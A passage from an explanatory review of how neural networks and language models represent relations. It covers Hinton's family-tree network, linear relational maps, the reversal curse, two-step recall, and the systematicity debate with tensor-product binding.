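To find out why so few matrices were enough, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. The map for the gender associated with an occupation also worked for university degrees and character traits, and it did better on traits than the traits' own map. The researchers concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of" or "gender of", rather than specific relations. The gender result is weak support by itself,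 since these maps scored only about 0.65 on questions with essentially two answers. But the pattern also appeared in groups of relations about countries and antonyms, and in two other language models.

A map that extracted only "a woman one generation up" couldn't distinguish Colin's aunts from his mother.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by removing or swapping parts of the maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, the full "capital" map gave the correct capital for 12. When they kept its constant b but replaced its matrix term with the one from the "largest city" map, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. For these relations, the constant seems to determine which attribute the map returns, while the matrix supplies information about the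 country. Swapping the matrices for an athlete's sport and playing position also made little difference. The relations in each pair are closely related, so the result may not extend to pairs such as "capital" and "currency".

If relations share their matrices, a system might produce the map for a relation it wasn't trained on. Christ and colleagues found that this worked for arithmetic: after training on some operations like "plus 6" and "times 9", their shared system produced maps for others that were right 96 percent of the time. For everyday relations, it worked only when the training set contained a near-duplicate of the new relation.

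### Why fathers are harder than capitals

Rohweder and colleagues repeated Hernandez's procedure on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The map agreed with the model on 87.5 percent of capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers, so the relation that opened this line of research in 1986 is among those the map fits worst.

Part of the explanation is how often the model saw each fact in training. Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared together with its answer in the training data of OLMo models. The average count for a relation correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how well its linear map could be used to edit the model's answers. In the seven-billion-parameter model, editing became almost perfectly reliable once subject and answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, even early in training. Most people and their fathers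 appear together less often than that, unlike France and Paris.

Rohweder and colleagues looked at the subject's vector instead. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for", used the model's derivatives to see which words the vector promoted, and checked how high the answer to the relation question ranked. This score is computed without the relation, yet it correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear map across 28 relations, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A linear map apparently works when the answer already ranks high among the words the vector promotes. The model mentioned the right country 96 percent of the time when it wrote freely about a city, but mentioned the father 11 percent of the time when it wrote about a person.

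Even so, the results for fathers and mothers were 38 and 30 percentage points lower than this score predicted. Almost every person has a different father, so the map must produce the right name out of hundreds. The figures are also hard to interpret because the scoring checks only the first token of an answer. In the dataset, 58 percent of the fathers' names share their first token with another father's name, so an answer of "John" can be counted as correct even if it refers to the wrong John.

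In Hinton's trees, a person has no properties except family relationships, so the vector for Colin only has to encode those. A language model's vector for a politician also has to support predictions about parties, elections and scandals. That difference may explain why a linear map works well for kinship in Hinton's trees but not in language models, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Misleading failures and misleading successes

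A poor fit may come from the method, as it did for multiplication in two dimensions. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence, such as its tense or language, from the sentence's vector alone. For language, the probe matched the answers of Llama-3.1-8B with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.98. Their version of the Jacobian method came close to the probe on truthfulness, but not on the other three properties they tested. But the probe had thousands of training sentences and at most 20 possible answers, so its success doesn't show that a linear map could identify people's fathers.

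A good fit can be just as misleading. Valer and colleagues noticed that if a model gives the same answer to everything, a map that ignores its input fits perfectly. Gemma-2-2B nearly always gave the same answer when they asked it whether sentences were subjective.

In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) looked for two matrices, L and R, such that La + Rb = 0 for related words a and b but not for unrelated ones. Setting both matrices to zero satisfies the first condition, so they added unrelated pairs to prevent this collapse, much as Paccanaro and Hinton had added wrong answers. They found zero error for word forms such as plurals, and large errors for relations in which words have several partners.

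This result could follow from algebra alone. Suppose the matrices accept India with Hindi, India with English and Britain with English. Subtracting the second equation from the sum of the other two gives L × Britain + R × Hindi = 0, so they must also accept Britain with Hindi, whatever the word vectors are. Plurals pair each word with only one other, but there were only about 100 pairs and each vector had hundreds of numbers, so random vectors would usually fit perfectly too. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured the error on the same pairs they had used for fitting and reported no random baseline, so the zero error is weak evidence about language models.

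### Approximating an answer and computing it

Even a linear map that always agrees with the model need not describe how the model works. Hernandez and colleagues tried to close this gap with an intervention. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used the map in reverse to calculate a change to his vector,

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

where o′ is the last-layer vector for a guitarist. (They used a simplified inverse that ignores the weakest directions in W.) The edit produced the intended answer 81 percent of the time on average across relations.

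That is good evidence that the directions in W matter to the model, but not that the later layers multiply by W, because those layers still run as usual after the edit, including their nonlinear steps. For almost every relation, editing also succeeded more often than the map agreed with the model, so an edit can work even where the map describes the computation poorly.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give an example in which the two claims come apart. Suppose a person's vector contains one block of numbers for each relation, with a code for the mother in one block and a code for the father in another. The network then needs only a selector. A simple one, for numbers x between 0 and 1, is

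ReLU(x + g − 1),

where g is 1 for the block that the question asks about and 0 for the rest. It passes the requested block through unchanged and turns every other number into zero. For the question "mother", this is exactly a linear map that copies one block, and Hernandez's method would recover it perfectly. Yet the network contains no "mother" matrix. One nonlinear selector serves every relation.

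Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations, and found this kind of solution. Linear maps could read the answers from the subjects' vectors almost perfectly, even for subjects the researchers had not used to fit the maps. The researchers then froze the model, invented a new set of random facts and calculated new subject vectors to match. With these vectors, the model answered many of the new questions, which it couldn't have done if its layers had stored the old facts.

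The model's mistakes also fit this account. When the vectors were too short to hold every fact, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were right answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. It was as if the model had named Colin's father when asked for his mother.

For full-sized language models, Ravfogel and colleagues have evidence only for the first claim. On facts that three such models got right, linear probes picked the correct first token 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. They didn't repeat the fact swap or the error analysis on those models, so we don't know whether a language model identifies someone's mother with a matrix, a selector or something else.

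## Does the network infer family facts it was never told?

After training, Hinton's network could name relatives that its training questions had left out. How much that shows depends on what the training data did contain, and researchers have used family data for three kinds of test:

- A missing-fact test asks about people the network knows from other facts. It might learn who Colin's parents, sister and uncles are, and then have to name his aunts.
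- A reversal test asks for a known fact the other way round. The network learns that Colin's father is James and then has to name James's son.
- A new-person test asks about someone who did not appear in the training data.

A network can pass one of these and fail another, and some of the disagreement since 1986 comes from mixing them up.

### Eight answers to four questions

Hinton trained the network twice, holding out the same four questions each time. It answered all four correctly after one run and three after the other. The correct outputs stood out less clearly on these questions than on the training questions.

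Luck isn't a plausible explanation, because an answer counts only if all 24 outputs fall on the correct side of 0.5. But the test is far too small to show how often the network would be right. Even if the eight answers were independent, seven out of eight would fit any true success rate from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent. They aren't, because both networks were tested on the same four questions. Hinton didn't say how he chose those questions, and if they were easy, both scores are too high. Even if they were chosen at random, a network that could answer only half of the 104 questions would get all four right about once in 17 tries.

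In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, Quinlan (1990) ran a broader test with FOIL, a program that learns explicit rules instead of weights. In each of 20 trials, he held out a new random set of four questions. Like Hinton, he counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all 24 people. FOIL answered 78 of the 80 questions correctly.

FOIL builds each rule by adding one condition at a time. Suppose it has to learn when person A is person B's aunt, and the question about Colin's aunts is missing from its training data. The other three questions about aunts provide 3 × 24 = 72 pairs of people, of which 6 are true. FOIL scores a possible condition by

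gain = n log₂(p_after / p_before),

where n is the number of true pairs that meet the condition, and p_before and p_after are the shares of true pairs before and after adding it. The condition "B is A's niece" leaves 8 pairs, 4 of them true, so its gain is 4 × log₂(6), or about 10.3. The four false pairs involve uncles, and the condition "A is somebody's wife" removes them. A second rule, with "nephew" in place of "niece", covers Alfonso's aunts and also answers the held-out question. Colin is the nephew of Arthur, Margaret, Charles and Jennifer, and only Margaret and Jennifer are wives.

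These rules work by reversing a known fact. Hinton's trees always allow this because every triple has a reverse. For example, if Margaret is Colin's aunt, then Colin is Margaret's nephew. With only four questions held out, the reverse of a held-out fact is nearly always in the training data. Hinton's test therefore mixed facts that were truly missing with facts the network could get by reversing a training example, so we can't tell from his scores how the network reached its answers.

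The difference between FOIL's 97.5 percent and the network's 87.5 percent could be due to chance, because the two systems made only three errors between them. If they were equally accurate, at least one of those three errors would be among Hinton's eight answers about a quarter of the time. Quinlan's result is more useful as evidence about the task, since it shows that the remaining facts nearly always contain enough information to answer a held-out question.

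### Holding out more

Paccanaro and Hinton later wrote that the 1986 network had trouble when more than four triples were missing, though they gave no scores. Their own method, linear relational embedding, represents people as vectors and relations as matrices, and it did better. With three numbers per person, it completed all 12 held-out triples, even when these included both of Colin's aunts. With six relations that ignored sex, it completed all 8 held-out triples in one test and 11 of 12 in another. They also tested it on the real family of one of them, which has 49 people and 644 triples, and errors rose only slowly as they held out more triples.

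The comparison with 1986 isn't exact, because Paccanaro and Hinton's system passed if the right person's vector was the closest to its output, while the older network had to put 24 outputs on the right side of a threshold. Their system always picks a person, even when asked for Christopher's father, who isn't in the tree. They suggested having it output "don't know" when no vector is close enough, which worked in early experiments with numbers. None of these family tests included a question without an answer.

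### Marcus's argument about new people

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, used the family-tree network as one of his three main examples of what such networks can't do. People can apply a relation such as "sister" to anybody, including someone they have only just heard of. Marcus argued that networks like Hinton's can't, because backpropagation trains the weights of each input and output unit separately. For the weight from unit i to output unit j, the steps of backpropagation combine to give

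Δw_ji = ε (d_j − y_j) y_j (1 − y_j) y_i,

with ε as the learning rate, y as activity and d as the target. An input unit that never comes on during training learns nothing, because its y_i is always zero. The formula also contains no other output unit's activity or target, so what one output unit learns doesn't transfer to the weights leading into another.

Marcus says a test item lies outside the training space if it has a feature value that never appeared in training. With one-hot inputs, every new person lies outside that space. He demonstrated the problem on a simpler task, copying strings of ten zeros and ones. He trained a network only on strings that ended in 0 and then gave it strings that ended in 1. It copied the other digits but still put 0 at the end. Changing the learning rate or adding hidden units and layers made no difference.

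Someone who learns that Cain's sibling is Abel can immediately infer that Abel's sibling is Cain. Marcus wrote that the family-tree network can't make this inference.

We can check this by following how training changes the weights. Suppose we add Cain and Abel to the network, each with a new input unit and a new output unit, and train it to answer (Cain, sibling) with Abel. Training adjusts the weights from Cain's input unit and raises the weights into Abel's output unit. Abel's input unit is off, so its weights stay random. Cain's output unit has a target of "off", so training can only push its activation down. If we then ask for Abel's sibling, the network starts from a random code for Abel, and it has only learned to keep Cain's output off. Marcus is right about this case, and no amount of training on other families would help.

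Hinton had recognized part of the problem in 1986. He imagined a new person called Jane and wrote that the network could make sensible guesses about her husband only if her code had the right units active, so a random code would not work.

### Known people are a different case

Marcus's argument is much weaker if the network has been trained on other facts about both people. Suppose we hold out the question (Charlotte, brother), whose answer is Colin, and train on everything else. Charlotte's input unit is on for the questions about her father, mother, uncles and aunts, so the network learns a code for her. Colin's output unit is on for six questions, including those about James's son and Margaret's nephew. The network also learns about "brother" from questions about the brothers of Victoria, Jennifer and several Italians.

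Training the output units separately matters less here too, because it affects only the last layer of weights. Facts about everyone in both families help shape the hidden layers below, and the network uses those layers to answer the question about Charlotte's brother.

This question is inside the training space by Marcus's own definition, since both of its input units appeared in training. He left open how well networks generalize within that space, saying it depends on details such as the number of hidden units and the learning rate. Hinton's scores show that a network can sometimes generalize this way, but not that it had learned to reverse facts, because it could have identified Charlotte's brother as her father's son instead.

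Two of Marcus's experiments suggest that a network can learn an item in one task and still fail to handle it in another. In one experiment, he trained a network to copy all ten digits and then to reverse strings, using only strings that ended in 0 for the second task. The network failed to reverse strings that ended in other digits, although it had already learned to copy those digits. Hinton's network had an advantage over Marcus's because it learned all 12 relations together.

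In the other experiment, a network learned that John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. When Marcus gave it "John blickets", with an invented verb, it predicted Mary and Susan about equally. After he trained it on "John blickets Susan", it predicted Mary less strongly, whereas a person would be at least as willing as before to accept "John blickets Mary".

The argument also depends on giving each person separate input and output units. Linear relational embedding uses the same vector for a person in both questions and answers, so a fact in which Abel is the answer also changes how he is represented in questions. Paccanaro and Hinton tested the scheme on a new person by leaving out all 14 triples that mentioned one researcher's father. Adding back a single triple naming his wife was enough to place him correctly. A triple naming one of his nephews left five errors, since a man with a nephew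 could be related to him by blood or by marriage.

Such a system could also handle Cain and Abel. Let a be Cain's vector, b Abel's, and R the matrix for "sibling". If the system has learned from other siblings that applying R twice leads back to the same person, then b = Ra gives

Rb = RRa = a,

so Abel's sibling is Cain. This works only if applying R twice also returns the new person's vector, which training on other siblings doesn't guarantee. Marcus accepted that some network designs could escape his limit. He thought those designs would be a way of building symbols and variables out of units, and so no alternative to them.

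### The reversal curse

A language model's inputs are tokens, so even an unfamiliar name usually consists of pieces that appeared many times in training. Marcus's argument about untrained input units therefore doesn't apply directly, but language models still turned out to have trouble with reversals.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains, GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have learned the pairings earlier. When the name came before the description in training, a model later given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability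 than a random name. Berglund and colleagues tried different model sizes, paraphrases of each fact, and extra examples that appeared in both orders, but none of these changes helped.

Marcus called this an error that "has endured for decades". In both failures, training never made the missing name the right answer to the question being tested. Cain was never the right answer to anything during training. In the celebrity experiment, the model was trained to continue the name with the film, but never the film with the name. However, Hinton's network would have no trained weights for a new person, while a language model has trained weights for every piece of the name.

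A fair test must also reverse each fact correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that when the two names are swapped, the relation usually has to change too. The reverse of "Colin's father is James" is "James's son is Colin". Reversing "father" requires knowing the child's sex, because the reverse could be "son" or "daughter".

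Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, wrote that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. To address this, they trained models on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. The models did far better on reversals.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what a remedy has to provide. Their training data gave most facts in both directions, so a model could learn that the relations were reversible. They held out the reverse of the remaining facts and compared three ways of training:

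- Next-token prediction is the usual method, in which the model predicts each token from those before it.
- Masked language modelling hides tokens anywhere in a sentence, and the model restores them from the words on both sides.
- Next-token prediction with masking shows the model a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, which it learns to predict.

The table shows the percentage of held-out reversals each method got right. For the last column, the researchers used masking but never hid the entity that answers the reversed question.

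| Facts | Next-token | Masked modelling | Next-token with masking | Answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities, 20 relations | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of invented things | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column explains the rest. If training never requires the model to produce Daphne Barrington's name from the film, the model can't do so later. Masking helps because it sometimes hides her name while leaving the film visible.

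Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a shared representation of a fact and its reverse, but found little sign of one. The hidden activations behind the two answers were far apart. In models trained with next-token prediction and masking, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. These models seem to store the two directions separately, although a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link. The largest model tested, Gemma-3 4B, has four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's largest models.

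### A thousand families

Some researchers have looked for remedies that keep next-token prediction, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used family trees to look for one in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, each structured like Hinton's English family without Margaret and Charles. The eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family.

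Kim and colleagues included all 36 facts in the training data for half of the families and withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers for the other half. For example, the model might read that Ebony's son is Julian and then have to name Julian's mother. This is a strict test of reversal because the training facts that start from Julian lead only to his siblings, wife or children, so the model can connect him to his mother only by reading a fact about her backwards.

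Kim and colleagues trained 27 language models from scratch, each with about 206 million parameters. They used nine settings of weight decay, from 0 to 6, and three sets of starting weights for each setting. All 27 models learned every training fact, but every model with weight decay below 1.0 failed the test. At higher settings, some models still failed and others were almost perfect.

At the highest learning rate, a weight decay setting of 1.0 shrinks each weight by 0.03 percent per step, and a setting of 6 shrinks it by 0.18 percent. Hinton used a slightly higher rate, 0.2 percent, so decay may also have helped with his four held-out questions. He gave no test scores for a network without decay.

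Weight decay and the format of the text may both help explain why next-token prediction succeeded here when it failed for Coda-Forno and colleagues. Kim and colleagues put all of a family's facts in one document and shuffled their order 1,000 times. The model therefore often had to predict Ebony's name after Julian's had appeared, which is close to the training signal that masking provides. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor mattered.

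### Looking for the bilinear relation

Kim and colleagues next asked what distinguished the models that succeeded. They took each person's activation vector at the last token of the name and tested how well a matrix map, an offset and a bilinear relation described these vectors. They fitted the matrices for the bilinear relation on 125 families and tested them on 125 others.

The right baseline is one third. Each family has three people who could be the answer for any relation, such as three mothers, so a probe that recognized the family and the relation but ignored the child would be right a third of the time. (The same goes for the models themselves. Kim and colleagues counted a model as failing if it scored below 40 percent, which is hardly better than picking one of the family's three mothers.)

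In the successful models, the bilinear probe scored above 95 percent in the middle layers, while the other two stayed near or below the baseline on average. The offset worked only for husbands and wives. In the failing models, all three probes did poorly on average, though a few had usable linear maps for single relations. This is good evidence because the probes were tested on new families, where a probe that had memorized its training pairs would fail.

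Kim and colleagues also checked whether the fitted matrices follow the algebra of bilinear relations, for instance whether the transpose of "husband" works for "wife". They tested four reversals and four products. Most of these derived matrices worked well in the same middle layers of the successful models, but not in the failing models. The reversals covered only spouses and siblings. Reversing "father" would give "child", which wasn't one of the eight relations.

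In the final test, the researchers trained the model to name a different husband for one woman, then checked whether related answers changed too. The new husband should now have her as his wife, and her children should have him as their father. The researchers made 50 such edits in each model, each time adjusting only part of a single layer. Successful and failing models both learned the new fact almost perfectly, but only the successful ones also changed the related answers reliably, and they preserved more of the unrelated facts.

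Across models, the best score on the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939), but a high correlation follows almost automatically if some models do well on both measures and the rest do badly on both. Kim and colleagues also didn't edit the bilinear relation itself, so the result doesn't show that it caused the edits to spread. Edits in layers 1 to 4 spread best, while the probe was most accurate in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits work best where the structure is still forming.

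Their experiment refutes the idea that next-token models can't learn reversals. It doesn't show whether ordinary language models store family relations this way, and Kim and colleagues say that question remains open.

### New people in the prompt

Modern models can also learn about new people from the prompt, without any change to their weights. Pashby's *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* tested this in September 2026 with 500 invented kinship problems. In one, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia and Ben are siblings, and the model must say how Julia, who is female, is related to Eric. The answer is "aunt".

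Each problem also came in a version with invented terms. The prompt defined "nuk (x,y)" as "x is a parent of y" and "wug (x,y)" as "x and y are siblings", and then stated the same facts in those terms, as nuk (Ben, Eric) and wug (Julia, Ben). A system that applied a rule such as "a parent's sister is an aunt" to the relations the prompt described should do equally well on both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly and when they could write up to 512 tokens of reasoning first.

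| Model | Ordinary terms, direct | Invented terms, direct | Ordinary terms, reasoning | Invented terms, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

There were 15 possible answers, so guessing would score about 7 percent. With ordinary terms, three of the four models almost always answered correctly about people they had never encountered, which Hinton's network couldn't do. But when they answered directly, all four did worse with invented terms, even though the prompt defined every term.

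In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the models had to give Adam's relation to Iris. With ordinary terms, all four models correctly answered "son-in-law". With invented terms, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and one answered "brother-in-law".

Some of the gap has more mundane causes. Qwen3.8-27B often gave answers that weren't on the accepted list, such as "sister" or "grandchild", which Pashby counted as wrong. For Qwen3.8-Max, most of the gap came from great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those 66 problems, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, which could be chance. The versions with invented terms were also longer and sometimes gave the facts in a different order.

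In a follow-up with harder problems, Pashby changed only the instructions for answering. Gemma 4 31B scored 92.0 percent with ordinary terms and 56.4 percent with invented ones. When the prompt listed the 15 possible English answers, those scores rose to 95.6 and 91.6 percent. The list contained no information about the family or the invented terms, so an inability to combine the facts can't explain much of the original gap. With the list, Qwen3.8-27B scored 9.8 points higher on invented terms than on ordinary ones. Pashby concludes that performance depends on how a problem is presented, but leaves open whether the models combine the facts in the same way in both versions.

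## Does the network represent who fills which role?

"John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John" contain the same words, so a network that recorded only which words were present couldn't tell them apart. Adding the words' vectors has the same flaw, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The network must also record which person is the agent (the one who hits) and which is the patient (the one who gets hit). Researchers call this the binding problem.

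In Hinton's family-tree network, the wiring determines which role each person fills. One group of units always represents the person in the question, and another always represents the answer. A language model has no units set aside for agents and patients, so it has to represent roles in some other way.

### Separate codes for each role

Hinton's wiring came from a more general proposal to give every role its own group of units. Each unit then stands for a feature of whoever fills that role. For example, one unit might be active only if the agent is male. The pattern for John as an agent need not resemble the pattern for John as a patient.

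Hinton himself raised two objections to storing several codes for one person. It seems wasteful, and it is unclear how anyone could know that the John in "John hit Mary" is the same person as the John in "Mary divorced John".

Hinton answered the first objection with an argument about memory. Suppose a network has to recall a fact from the clue that John is the agent. If the clue consists of one code for "John" and another for "agent", it also fits "Mary divorced John", which mentions John and has an agent. The network needs a code for the combination, John as agent. Similarly, filling the blank in "c-ip" requires codes for letters in particular positions, because "epic" also contains a c, an i and a p, but its c and p are in the wrong places. A conventional program can store a single symbol for John and use a separate procedure to search for facts. Hinton thought a network would do better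 with codes that trigger the right memory directly.

To answer the second objection, Hinton suggested also keeping one standard code for each person, with a mechanism that translates between it and the role codes. He had described such a mechanism in 1981 but left it out of the 1986 paper. The one-hot units do part of this job in the family-tree network. Victoria has one input unit and one output unit, and Hinton knew both stood for her, but no connection in the network links them.

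### Finding a mother's brother

This causes trouble when a question has two steps. Colin's mother is Victoria, and Victoria's brother is Arthur. The network can produce each answer separately, so it seems that feeding the first answer back in would give Colin's mother's brother.

The network's internal code for an answer won't work as the code for that person in the next question. When Victoria is the answer, the six units of the fourth layer hold a pattern that suits the weights above them. When she is the subject of a question, the six person units in the second layer hold a pattern that comes from her input weights. Both groups might contain a unit for nationality, but it could be the first unit in one group and the fifth in the other, and it could be high for the English in one and low in the other. Copying the six numbers from the fourth layer to the second would probably produce a code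 that doesn't match any person.

Copying from the output units does work, because each person has one. A separate program could detect that Victoria's output unit is on and then switch on her input unit. For "Colin's aunt's husband", the program would have to enter the aunts one at a time. Margaret's and Jennifer's output units would both be on, and switching on both input units at once would add their weights together, which never happened in training.

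Linear relational embedding doesn't have this problem, because Paccanaro and Hinton used the same vector for a person in both questions and answers. Multiplying Colin's vector by the "mother" matrix and then by the "brother" matrix should give a result near Arthur's vector.

### Two-step recall in language models

Language models have a similar difficulty when they answer a two-step question directly. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall John Lennon, the middle entity, and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues traced where each step happens. The middle entity tended to appear in the early layers, at the last token of the song title. The second step then happened in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

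The model may identify Lennon too late to look up his wife, because each layer has its own weights and the fact that Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono may be stored in layers that the computation has already passed. To test this, Biran and colleagues took an activation vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 percent of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such move produced the right answer. This is a generous measure, since they tried many pairs of layers and needed only one to work, but it still shows that a model can have the information it needs at a layer where it can't use it.

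In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained small models on invented facts and on some of the two-step conclusions that follow from them. The models learned to draw new conclusions only when training continued long after they had fitted the training data. Even then, they couldn't combine two facts that had appeared in training but never in a two-step example. The paper's explanation was that the lower layers store facts for the first step, while the upper layers need their own copy for the second. Training puts a copy of a fact there only if some example uses it as a second step. Making the layers share weights helped. Hinton's network has much the same split, since what it learns about Victoria as an answer doesn't change her code as the subject of a question.

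A model can also write down the middle step. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers again, much as a separate program could copy Victoria from Hinton's output units to his input units. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained existing models further on invented facts, with the two facts for each question in separate documents. The models could combine the facts when they wrote out the middle step, but did no better than chance when they answered directly. All three groups used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's best systems.

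### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the most famous criticism of role codes in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that such networks can't explain how minds work, except by describing the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is about systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Unlike a real speaker, someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book might know how to say one of these sentences and not the other, because one can learn any page without the rest. They explain systematicity by proposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one already has everything it needs to form the other.

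Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference between classical machines and networks with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The first, which they call classical, writes symbols on a tape. The expression "A and B" contains the symbol A as a part, and a single rule covers every expression of that form. The second machine is a network with one node for "A and B" and another for A, and activity in the first node switches on the second. The node for "A and B" has no parts, even though its label does. Someone could therefore build a network that infers A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". The network architecture doesn't rule out such gaps, which Fodor and Pylyshyn claim human minds don't have.

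They then argued that Hinton's role codes leave systematicity unexplained. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are both basic features, they are no more closely related than "John as agent" and "has a handle". A network could therefore represent John as an agent without being able to represent him as a patient.

Sentences with two clauses cause another problem. In this scheme, the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes a set of features: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. The belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally produces the same set. One could add more specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculated that a language would then need roughly as many features as it has sentences.

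The first criticism applies only partly to the family-tree network. Hinton's code for a person is distributed, so what the network learns about one person carries over to similar people. But this works only within a role, and nothing makes the code for a person in a question resemble the code for the same person as an answer. The second criticism doesn't apply to the network, which handles one triple at a time, but a language model that reads whole paragraphs can't avoid the problem so easily.

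Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network could have structured representations if someone used it to build a symbol system. But they thought the network would then be a description of how symbols are implemented, and so no rival to the symbolic theory. McLaughlin (2009) presents this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. Networks fail as a theory of the mind's architecture if they can't explain systematicity, and they aren't an alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by implementing one.

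### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky developed a reply in the late 1980s and set it out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Every role has a vector, and so does every filler, which is a person or thing that can fill a role. Multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector binds the two and produces a grid of numbers called a tensor product. Adding the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives the code for the whole sentence.

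In this example, John = (2, 1), Mary = (1, 3), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). The example omits the verb, which would have its own role.

| Code | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Sum for "John hit Mary" | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Mary as agent | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| John as patient | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Sum for "Mary hit John" | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

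The two sentences now have different codes. To find out who did the hitting, we need a vector u that gives 1 when multiplied by the agent vector and 0 when multiplied by the patient vector. Here u = (1, −1). Multiplying each row of the first sum by u gives

(3 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) = (2, 1),

which is John. The same calculation on the second sum gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), which is Mary. This step is called unbinding. It is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

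John as agent and John as patient are different patterns, as Hinton wanted, but the same rule builds both from the same vector for John. A system that has the vectors for John, Mary and the two roles can therefore represent a sentence with either person as the agent and the other as the patient. The patterns are large, however, because combining a filler vector of 100 numbers with a role vector of 10 takes a grid of 1,000.

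Hinton's layout is close to a special case of this scheme. If agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1), the left column of the grid holds only the agent and the right column only the patient, so each role has its own group of units. But John has the same pattern in both columns of the grid, whereas Hinton's network learned a separate pattern for each group.

It's debatable whether this gives Fodor and Pylyshyn what they asked for. On their tape, the symbol for John is physically part of the sentence. In the grid for "John hit Mary", the 3 at the top left is John's 2 plus Mary's 1, and no number belongs to John alone. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part one can only recover by calculation isn't really there and so can't cause anything. But unbinding is a weighted sum, which the next layer of a network computes anyway. Researchers can test whether a particular network uses John's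 vector in this way.

### The same concept found twice

Binding a filler to a fixed role is the same as multiplying it by a matrix. In the example, binding to "patient" turns any filler (p, q) into the grid with rows p, p and q, q. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss this more general form, in which an ordered pair (x, y) has the code

r = Ax + By,

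with a different matrix for each position. Swapping x and y changes the result, and if the matrices are suitable, one can read both items back.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how a sparse autoencoder could list one concept as two features, depending on which word the concept belongs to. Suppose a model adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one, so that the new vector is x + Ay, where x represents the current word, y represents the previous word, and A is a matrix. If v is the direction for a concept, the concept appears as v when it belongs to the current word and as Av when it belongs to the previous word. With a random A, these two directions are nearly at right angles, so an autoencoder would list them as separate features, and a researcher might never notice that they stand for the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features.

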